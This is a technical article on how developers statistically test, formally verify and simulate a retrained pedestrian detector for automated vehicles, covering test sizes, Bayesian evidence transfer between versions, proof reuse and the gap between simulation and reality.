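If all 29,956 encounters pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. This means that a detector that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The 95% is not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit, which also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

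The test often rejects good detectors as well. One with half the permitted miss rate passes only 22% of the time.

### What one failure costs

A developer can allow some failures if the test is longer. The table gives the number of encounters needed for the same claim, and the chance that two acceptable detectors pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters | Passes if it misses 1 in 20,000 | Passes if it misses 1 in 100,000 |
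|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. If a team plans for no failures, sees one, and carries on to 47,400 encounters in the hope of seeing no more, a detector exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns against extending a failed test. If the team changes the detector in response to the failure, the changed detector needs a new test.

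A sequential test applies a stopping rule after each failure. If a team fixes the rule in advance, it can continue testing after a failure without increasing the error rate. Sequential tests save work mainly when failures occur. At 99% confidence, a common sequential test can finish sooner than the failure-free test only if its settings allow it to reject an acceptable system more than 92% of the time.

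### Why video frames are not separate tests

At ten frames a second, 29,956 frames are 50 minutes of video. That is too little driving to establish a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, because a detector's misses tend to cluster within an approach, as with the stop signs.

A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of those frames. With 60 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the 29,956 frames provide about as much information on the miss rate as 980 independent frames. Counting each encounter once is simpler.

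Encounters can also depend on each other. If a team records 30,000 of them on one route in one summer, they share the same streets, weather and camera. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision of a safety monitor, rather than each camera image, as one trial, and still consider the trials approximately independent at best. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives confidence bounds for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent.

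The log also has to record the type of each failure. In an illustration by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. Two misses support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 7,900 at 95% confidence. If the log records only "four failures", all four could have been misses, which would support a limit of only 1 in 5,500. Even assuming the worst may not be safe, because Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to use such coarse data cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

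### Comparing two models on the same encounters

Comparing two models takes far fewer encounters than showing that one model meets an absolute limit, because both models can run on the same recordings. McNemar's test uses only the encounters in which the models disagree. If both models miss equally often, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the probability, if that is so, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. The table applies the exact version of the test to the flip counts from the previous section's example.

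| | Found only by the new model | Found only by the old model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 encounters | 60 | 40 | 5.7% |
| Day (9,000) | 50 | 15 | below 0.01% |
| Night (1,000) | 10 | 25 | 1.7% |

The overall improvement is not quite significant at the usual 5% threshold. A common shortcut, (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0, gives a p-value of 4.6%, just under the threshold. A developer who chooses the formula after seeing both results can therefore get either answer. The day and night results are clearer, and they point in opposite directions.

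Pairing the results by encounter makes the test much more sensitive. If the team had instead compared 500 misses with 480 as if they came from separate drives, the p-value would be about 50%.

### Showing that the new model is no worse

A large p-value does not show that two models are equally good. In a test on 500 night encounters, for example, the old model finds six pedestrians that the new model misses, and the new model finds four that the old one misses. The p-value is 0.75, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the new model could still miss 1.4 more pedestrians in every 100 than the old one. A test this small would often fail to detect that difference, and a smaller test would fail more often.

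A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first fixes a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate that would be acceptable, and the new model passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With b encounters in which only the new model finds the pedestrian, c in which only the old one does, and n in total, the upper 95% limit on the increase is approximately

(c − b)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

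If the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the new model passes for all encounters combined, where the limit is −0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 points, but fails at night, where the limit is 1.50 + 0.97 = 2.47 points. It would have passed at night with a margin of 3 points, so the developer must derive the margin from the safety requirement and set it before seeing the data.

A model can also fail this test because there are too few encounters. The test's power is the probability that it shows an equally good model to be no worse. If the models disagree in 3.5% of night encounters, as in the example, 80% power requires about 8,700 encounters, not 1,000. Halving the margin quadruples that number, and halving the share of disagreements halves it. Training methods that reduce flips therefore reduce the testing needed to compare two versions.

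Margins can add up over a series of releases. If each of ten new models has a miss rate 0.5 points higher than the one before, each can pass its own comparison while the miss rate rises by 5 points in total. The developer should therefore also test each model against a fixed limit or against the same early version.

### Testing many slices

Dividing the data into slices can reveal a regression such as the one at night, but it also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 50 slices at the 5% threshold and nothing has changed in any of them, an average of 2.5 will appear to have changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 92% if the slices are independent.

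The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of slices. With two slices the threshold is 2.5%, so the night result, with a p-value of 1.7%, remains significant. With 50 slices the threshold is 0.1%, so the same 25 flips against 10 are no longer significant.

This correction makes rare regressions much harder to find. A slice might contain 200 encounters with wheelchair users, in each of which the new model has a 2% chance of missing someone the old model detected and no chance of detecting someone the old model missed. At the 5% threshold, McNemar's test needs at least six new misses to find a significant difference, and the chance of seeing that many is about 21%. At 0.1%, it needs at least 11, and the chance is less than 1%. The correction reduces the number of false alarms the developer has to investigate, but it also makes a real loss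 for a small group of people easier to miss.

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by naming a few critical slices in advance and requiring the new model to pass a non-inferiority test in every one. A model that is unacceptably worse in any slice then has at most a 5% chance of release, even without a correction for multiple testing. But with ten independent slices and 80% power in each, a model as good as the old one passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires 98% power per slice, which takes 2.2 times as many encounters.

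In the remaining slices, the developer can treat a low p-value as a sign of a possible regression and test for it on new recordings. Retesting on the original recordings would confirm many false alarms, for the same reason that an overused test set becomes unreliable.

### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark is the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The failure-free formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

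That only shows that the cars are no worse than the benchmark. Showing that they are better takes

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

miles, where λ₀ is the human rate, λ is the true rate of the cars, and the two constants stand for 95% confidence and 80% power. If the cars are 20% safer than people, n is more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are 5% safer, it is 215 billion. More frequent events need much less driving: 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would show that the cars are no worse than people on those measures. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, and recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

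These distances now look more attainable than they did then. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the 275-million-mile figure applies to a single, unchanged system with no deaths, and developers update their vehicles during the years it takes to drive that far.

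If the requirement is applied strictly, each new version starts from zero miles. The fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so with monthly releases no version would complete more than 1% of the required distance. To count any of the old version's miles, a developer needs an argument that they are evidence of the new version's safety.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what engineers knew beforehand. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test data. But nobody knows a full prior, and when testing produces few or no failures, the shape people assume for it can determine the result.

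Researchers including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some target. Many priors fit that statement, so the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

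When a test has no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. With θ the prior confidence in the target ε, and p the limit to be shown, it puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence after n successes is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the detector with a limit of 1 in 10,000 has a target of 1 in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence that it meets the target, about 8,300 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that it meets the limit. With 50% prior confidence, it takes about 32,700 encounters, more than the ordinary test requires.

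*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the human death rate, with a target 100 times safer. Prior confidence of 90% reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% raises them to 476 million. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the driving only had to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

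This method loses its advantage when failures occur. After 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that the ordinary method supports with 5 billion. The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a claim about a limit on the failure rate can be too optimistic for a claim about the expected rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for the probability of no failure in future operation.

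### Counting the old version's record

Zhao and colleagues transfer evidence from version A to version B by adding the assumption that, before B is tested, the assessor has confidence φ that B's failure rate is no higher than A's. They include thorough retraining of a network among the changes that need this assumption.

In the paper's worked example, A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The number of miles its replacement, B, must then drive without a death depends almost entirely on φ.

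| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% prior confidence that it is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that A started with 90% prior confidence that it met a very strict target, which is a stronger assumption than B's. A longer record for A at first reduces the miles B needs, but can eventually increase them. If A has driven an enormous distance without a death, its failure rate is probably tiny, and the small prior chance that B is worse becomes a serious concern.

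The same formula applies to the detector. Suppose the old model has handled 30,000 encounters without a miss, with the same target and 90% prior confidence. At φ = 99% the new model needs no test encounters of its own, at 95% it needs about 5,600, and at 80% it needs about 22,400. Because raising φ from 95% to 99% removes about 5,600 test encounters, engineers have to justify the value they use.

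This is hard for a retrained network. A lower average error is not enough, because errors move from one slice of the data to another. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 percentage points is not enough either, because that margin is 50 times the permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000. A record of earlier retrainings could help. If 99 of the last 100 had a failure rate no higher than their predecessor's, a φ of 99% would be plausible. Few developers will have such a record or be able to measure such low rates for each version. Until they can, the prudent choice is to calculate the result for several values of φ and test the new model as if the lowest defensible value were true.

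Salako and Muhammad describe two later extensions. One combines the old record with prior confidence that the software has no faults, which hardly suits a neural network known to make errors. The other is Bishop and colleagues' "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet starts with limited exposure and each period of safe operation justifies somewhat more.

### Estimates for each situation

Random driving rarely produces the conditions in which a detector is weakest. CUBICS, by Herd and colleagues, estimates a detector's performance separately in each situation. Its test images contain 24,650 labelled people, but only 22 of them appear in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector found five of these. Its recall in those conditions is about 0.25, compared with 0.65 both in clear daylight and overall.

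At that rate, a developer recording at random would have to capture over a million people to get 1,000 in fog at dawn or dusk. A developer who estimates the failure rate for each situation separately can record in fog on purpose, then multiply each rate by how often the situation occurs and add up the results. These frequencies stay valid after the model is replaced, as long as the car's use does not change. The failure counts apply only to the old model, but the developer can run the new one on the same recordings.

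CUBICS gives the same overall recall as simple pooling, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with little data. The data include only 22 people in fog, so the estimate still varies between 0.22 and 0.28 depending on the assessor's prior.

The method assumes that within a situation every outcome has the same probability of failure and that the order of outcomes does not matter. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions that the categories are too broad to separate, such as dark clothing at night. Finer categories help but leave fewer examples in each. In its general form the method also multiplies the probabilities of weather and time of day as if they were independent, although fog is more common at dawn. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has listed.

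### Dividing the claim into parts

Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to shorten road tests of driver assistance systems, using emergency braking as their example. They focus on braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | How it saves driving | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Count the hazard, not the harm | if 1 in 20 false brakings causes a collision, the limit on false brakings is 20 times looser | the 1 in 20 is correct for this system |
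| Count precursors | estimate how often the system wrongly predicts a collision, and how often that leads to braking | the second figure has not changed since earlier systems |
| Demanding routes | drive where failures are likely, then reweight the results | the developer knows how common such conditions are in normal use |
| Extreme value analysis | extrapolate from near misses to failures | the near misses follow a distribution that also describes the failures |
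| Redundant sensors | test each channel against a looser limit | the channels do not fail for the same reasons |

The chances of error add up when a claim has two parts, so a developer who wants 95% confidence overall needs, for example, 97.5% for each part. For precursors, Betschinske and colleagues discuss running the new software on recordings from an earlier vehicle, but the developer must then show that the recordings produce the same distribution of false predictions as the new vehicle would. They also warn that software changes weaken any prior taken from earlier systems. All ten methods have gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none can fully replace road tests.

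Redundancy appears to reduce the required testing the most. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters. Showing the 1 in 100 rate at 97.5% confidence takes only 368 encounters without a failure for each sensor, while showing the 1 in 10,000 rate directly for the pair takes 29,956 at 95% confidence. But if a shared cause, such as a person almost hidden behind a parked van, defeats both sensors in 0.5% of encounters, the pair fails at least 50 times as often as the 1 in 10,000 limit. A test of 368 encounters would show no failure from that cause about one time in six.

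*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes an obstacle detection system for unstaffed freight trains that relies on redundancy. The system has three modules with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. The calculated hazard rate is below one per 10 million hours at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone, provided the redundant channels are statistically independent.

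Neural networks often violate this condition. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks and found that both were wrong on about 24% of the images; if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 9%. A replacement can therefore improve its own channel but weaken the redundant system. If the new camera network starts from the same public backbone as the network in another channel, the two may begin to miss the same people, and testing each channel separately would not reveal this. The developer has to run the new network alongside the unchanged channels on the same encounters and count how often they fail together.

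## Carrying mathematical proofs over to a changed network

Tests sample a network's behaviour. Formal verification instead proves a property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has recorded. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write the claim as

for all x in D_in: f(x) is in D_out

where f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs and D_out is the set of safe outputs. For example, D_in might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. D_out would then contain every output in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. A program called a verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample, and often runs out of time before it finds either.

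The proof holds for one set of weights and one set of inputs, D_in. Retraining changes the network's function f, and adding new conditions enlarges D_in. After either change, the proof no longer applies, although the property may still be true.

### A proof with room to spare

Suppose a developer has proved that the old network scores "pedestrian" at least 0.30 above every other class for all images in the set. If each score of the new network differs from the old one by at most 0.10 on these images, the pedestrian score can fall by at most 0.10 and every other score can rise by at most 0.10. The pedestrian score therefore stays at least 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10 above the others. "Pedestrian" remains the highest-scoring class as long as each score differs by less than 0.15.

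The developer also has to prove the limit of 0.10 for the whole set, because testing measures the difference only on the test images. Training the new network to imitate the old one makes small differences more likely but doesn't guarantee them. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the standard file format for verification problems can now describe properties that involve several networks. A developer can therefore state a limit on the difference between two models directly, but a verifier still has to prove it.

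### Reusing the old proof layer by layer

Many verifiers calculate a range for each layer that contains every value the layer can produce. Cheng and Yan call these ranges state abstractions. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so a changed network's values may still fall within them.

In one of their examples, two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and feed three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
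n₂ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂)
n₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The next layer calculates n₄ = max(0, 2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃). Since n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3, the verifier puts the upper limit of n₄ at 12. If the inputs can now go up to 1.1, this limit rises to 12.4, which is outside the old range. But because n₁ and n₂ are never large at the same time, an exact calculation gives a maximum of only 6.2. The old proof covers the rest of the network for any n₄ up to 12, so it also holds for the larger input set, and only two layers needed a new check.

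After retraining, the developer has to check every changed layer. Suppose fine-tuning changes the factor on n₂ from 2 to 2.1, with inputs between −1 and 1. The second layer fails when checked alone, because n₁ = n₂ = 3 and n₃ = 0 would give 12.3, but it passes when checked together with the first layer, because the true maximum is 6.3. Larger groups of layers are harder to check but more likely to pass. In a six-layer network, a developer could check layers 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 in parallel.

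If a group fails, the developer calculates a wider range for it and continues through the network until a later result fits inside its old range. If that never happens, the developer may have to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan describe two other parts of a proof that developers can reuse:

- **A Lipschitz constant** limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the constant is 100, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, and outputs from −10 to 10 are safe. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output changes by at most 2 and stays between −1 and 10. This works for a larger input set, but retraining voids the constant too.
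- **A network abstraction** is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the developer can show that it also covers the retrained network, the proof about the simpler network applies to both.

Exact verifiers split a problem into cases, such as whether a neuron is on or off. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new proof from the case splits that worked for the old network, provided the two networks have the same architecture. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results only between related questions about one unchanged network, so it does not help with a replacement. Its results may also not hold for a larger input set, because a case the verifier had ruled out may become possible.

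### The experiment on a model car

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of layer ranges on a 1/10-scale lane-following car. The car's network takes a 224×224-pixel image and outputs one number, which sets the next point to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, largely because the available tools could not handle the whole network.

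The input set therefore consisted of feature values instead of images. For each feature, the team recorded the lowest and highest values in its data and added a margin. When a feature value from one of the car's images fell outside its range, the team widened that range. They made new versions of the network by freezing the convolutional layers and fine-tuning the rest.

| Recheck time | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
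|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger input set | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Changed weights | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The safety property held in every case. The percentages are relative to the time the original proof took. For changed weights, they include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing time was higher. The saving was smallest in case 1 because the original proof was quick.

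These savings apply to the smallest kind of replacement. If retraining also changes the convolutions, the same image produces different feature values, and the recorded ranges no longer apply. A network of a different design may have no matching layers.

### Choosing safe weights in advance

Before retraining, a developer can also decide which changes are acceptable. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) does this by verifying a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. The proof holds as long as the new weights are inside the intervals. Wider intervals allow larger changes but make the calculated output ranges looser, so the proof is more likely to fail.

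Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest region of weights in which every network meets a performance specification, such as 90% accuracy on the old task. In practice the region is a box, with one interval per weight. Suppose an image of a pedestrian produces two features with values 2 and 1, so the pedestrian score is 2w₁ + w₂. If w₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, the score lies between 2.2 and 2.8. If no other class can score above 2.0, every network in the box classifies this image correctly. The share of sample images that pass this check is a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box on that sample.

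An optimiser widens the box while penalising any violation of the accuracy limit, and a final calculation certifies the result. The developer can then retrain with any data and any method, and project the new weights into the box. If retraining gives w₁ = 1.3 and the box's upper limit for w₁ is 1.1, projection sets w₁ to 1.1. To protect several earlier tasks, the weights must stay within the overlap of the boxes for those tasks.

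The largest box is not always the most useful, because the optimiser can gain volume by freeing weights that hardly affect the output. In one test on handwritten digits, a network restricted to such a box reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits. Accuracy rose to about 73% when a small sample of the new task guided the choice of weights to free, although the guarantee covers only the old task.

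| Data | Network | Weights that could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | two convolutional layers and one dense layer | all | accuracy competitive with methods that give no guarantee, but falling in the harder settings as tasks were added |
| Small photographs in ten classes, learned two at a time | ResNet18 | final classifier | competitive accuracy, but in one setting the guaranteed minimum was below what other methods achieved |
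| Hate speech and sentiment in text | large language models, frozen | one linear layer | a useful guaranteed minimum on the original data, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data |

The bounds become looser as a network gets deeper or wider. Small changes in early layers affect every later layer, so the method barely changes those early layers. The extra computing is moderate. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. An earlier method, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), took 70 seconds, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that its intervals often shrank until the network could hardly learn.

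### Why a sample leaves a chance of failure

The calculation over the box is a proof for the sample images, but the developer needs a claim about future ones. An unlucky sample may contain too few difficult images. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − β,

true accuracy ≥ certified accuracy on the sample − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of independent images. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified 95% supports a claim of 91.1%. The images for the final check also have to be different from those used to choose the box, for the same reason that developers need a fresh test set.

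This correction is too coarse for rare failures. To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer using it would need about 150 million encounters without a miss, compared with 29,956 for the failure-free test in the previous section. The developer could apply that test to the box instead, but the network would have to detect the pedestrian in every encounter even with the worst weights in the box.

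A guaranteed average also allows negative flips. The developer could require every network in the box to pass each case in the permanent test collection, but once the new model exists, running it on those recordings is simpler and gives an exact answer. The advance guarantee is most useful when the old data are no longer available or when full revalidation after every update would cost too much.

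### How close the tools are to a full-size detector

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on shared problems. The table shows the 2026 results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Problem | Proved | Disproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified YOLO detector, images 52 pixels square | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| VGG-16 classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, images 30–64 pixels square | 0 | 36 | 45 |

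The VGG-16 result shows that a large number of weights does not by itself prevent a proof. Difficulty also depends on the network's design, how developers trained it and how many pixels may change, which ranges from one to all of them in the VGG-16 problems.

The YOLO result is the most relevant to vehicles, but the organisers describe a greatly simplified problem. The network has a much smaller backbone than the original, and its input has about 1/340 as many pixels as a 1,280 by 720 camera frame. The property requires only that at least one box still predicts the same object. It applies to the raw output, before the system removes duplicate boxes.

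*VerifIoU* (2024) addresses the position of the box by proving limits on the overlap (IoU) for a detector that marks a single runway. It leaves duplicate removal and YOLO models to future work. *ROSAR* (2024) considers formal verification of real-world detectors infeasible in most cases, and *LipSSD* (2026) describes it as not yet applicable to large detection models. *LipSSD* also discusses median smoothing, which gives guarantees for boxes and classes but is hard to use when a detector must respond quickly.

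Training a network to be easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list classifiers trained this way on small photographs. One classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove its answer for 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove its answer for 35.5%.

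Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. A developer who relies on a proof should repeat it with a second verifier.

Cheng and Yan's method cannot overcome these limits, because it reuses an old proof and a full-size detector usually has none. The weight region of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues does not require a proof about pixels, so it could suit a small detection head on a frozen backbone. Neither study tested a detector, though, and the DINOv3 detector's head alone has 100 million weights. For now, both methods are more realistic for small networks with few inputs, such as the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons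 each.

### From pixels to pedestrians

A proof for all small changes to one photograph covers only that pedestrian, in that pose and on that street. Even for the same scene, a limit of 8/255 per pixel is small. In the haze test described earlier, white haze at ε = 0.04 changes a black pixel by more than that. In another VNN-COMP problem, the input set represents real camera movements, but they are as small as 0.01 mm.

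To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, a developer would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one, which nobody has.

One substitute is a network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP problem, such a network produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, controlled by five numbers, and verification tools try to prove or disprove that a second network estimates that distance correctly. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but a real vehicle may look different from all of them.

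*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) puts a second network into the specification. The property to be proved could then be that the driving network orders the car to stop whenever the second network recognises a stop sign. This brings the proof closer to the real requirement, but makes it depend on the second network. If both networks overlook faded signs, the property can be true even though the car drives past one.

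A proof about a detector also does not cover the tracker or the brakes. Luo et al. (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, criticise earlier methods for treating networks in isolation. Their method covers the network that finds key points on an object and the calculation of the object's position and orientation from those points. For a braking system, a developer would have to extend the proof through several more steps and over a sequence of frames.

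## Replay, simulation and silent running in vehicles

Developers use four methods to examine how a vehicle will drive with a new detector, since a good score or a mathematical proof for the detector does not show this. They replay recorded sensor data, drive a simulated vehicle, drive a real one on a test track, and run the new model silently on the road, where its output controls nothing. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies and found that they combine several test environments because each produces different evidence. Testers also return to earlier environments when the software changes.

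Suppose the candidate is the pedestrian detector from the 10,000-encounter example, which finds more people than the old model by day but fewer at night.

| Test | What goes in | What testers measure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | recorded camera and lidar data | changes in detections and computing time | what would have followed a different decision |
| Simulation | a virtual scene that responds to the car | collisions, braking, distances | failures that depend on details of real sensor data |
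| Test track | a real car and staged scenes | the same, plus delays in hardware and brakes | the variety of real streets, and scenes too dangerous to stage |
| Silent running | live sensor data from the road | disagreements with the old model or the driver | errors that both models make, and how the car would drive with the new model |

### What a recording leaves out

In one night recording, the old model detects a pedestrian 40 m ahead. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, starts braking 0.3 s later at 4 m/s² and stops about 12 m short of her. When the developer replays the recording, the new model detects her only at 25 m. By then the recorded car has slowed to 37 km/h, and it stops safely because the old model had already triggered the brakes. With the new model in control, the car would still be travelling at 50 km/h at 25 m. With the same delay and deceleration, it would hit her at about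 18 km/h.

Once the two models lead to different decisions, the recorded images come from the wrong positions and speeds. The pedestrian might also have behaved differently, for example by jumping back from a car that was not slowing down. A developer can estimate the effect of the first different decision, as in this example, but the estimate becomes less reliable with each second that follows.

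Replay is still the fairest way to compare detections, because both models receive the same input. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes running new software on the company's historical driving logs at large scale. In a second method, the new software drives on public roads with a trained operator on board, and Waymo simulates only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. This method depends much less on simulation, since the new software controls the car for most of the drive, but it exposes other road users to that software and covers far fewer miles. Waymo considers neither simulation nor driving sufficient alone.

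### Simulation in which the car changes the scene

A closed-loop simulator generates sensor data for the car's current position and passes it to the detector. The rest of the driving software turns the detections into a steering or braking command. The simulator then moves the car and the other road users and generates new sensor data. In the night encounter, the late detection would lead to late braking and a simulated collision.

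*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that do not occur on the road. Either can distort a comparison of two models. For example, if the simulator draws pedestrians at night with unrealistically sharp outlines, the new model may detect them all, and the test would not reveal its weakness at night.

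*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists noise from heat, rounding of measured values and interference from the surroundings among the differences between real and simulated sensors. Driving simulators such as the widely used CARLA calculate lidar data by tracing rays from the sensor to the objects in the scene. Unless the simulator also models how surfaces reflect light, a black car returns as many points as a white one.

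### How large the gap is

Published measurements of the gap between simulation and reality range from very large to almost none, largely because researchers measure different things. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the images themselves, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. Pure simulation scored 0.21. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual objects, scored 0.93 and reduced the lidar error by more than 60%. Much of a mixed-reality image can be real, which probably explains most of the improvement. The test's normal operating range was only 40 to 120 cm, so the figures may not apply to a full-size car.

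Detection results are more informative than how realistic an image looks, because a detector may cope with an image that looks wrong to people or fail on one that looks right. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a vehicle detector performed worse on simulated data than on real recordings, even though the researchers had set up the simulated sensors to match the real ones. They attribute most of the loss to the sensor data and a smaller part to differences in the surroundings. They also note that similar losses occur between two real cars with different sensors.

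*DriveE2E* found that models keep their relative performance when researchers train and test them on the same type of sensor data. That is encouraging for comparisons between models, but a developer replacing a model usually trains both the old and new models on real data and tests them on simulated data. One model may lose more performance than the other when the data changes from real to simulated.

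*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. Detectors trained only on simulated data from CARLA performed poorly on real data. Each additional 10% of real data in the training set raised mean average precision (mAP) by about 0.01 on average.

Measured by the car's planned path, the gap can almost vanish. *RealEngine* (2025) recreated recorded scenes and gave driving models either the real or the simulated camera and lidar data. The gap between their planning scores was about 1%, calculated as

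gap = |real score − simulated score| / larger of the two scores

A planner that scored 0.900 on real data and 0.891 on simulated data would have a gap of 1%. A gap this small can hide larger differences, because losses in some scenes can cancel gains in others, and a missed pedestrian on the pavement may not change the planned path. The test was also non-reactive, so the simulator did not have to model how the scene would respond to a different decision.

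*SaLF* (2025) offers a more useful design for testing a simulator. It ran the same driving software on real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences, then compared the detections, the predicted movements of other road users and the planned paths. It also moved the virtual camera 2 m to each side, because a closed-loop simulator has to show views that the recording car never had. On all three comparisons, the gap between real and simulated results was smaller for *SaLF* than for an earlier simulator.

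*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) repeated real drives in a virtual environment, once with the recorded perception results and once with simulated sensor data and a working perception module. The car drifted from its real route by a similar amount in both cases. That supports using the simulator for driving tests, but two detectors can produce similar routes while missing different people.

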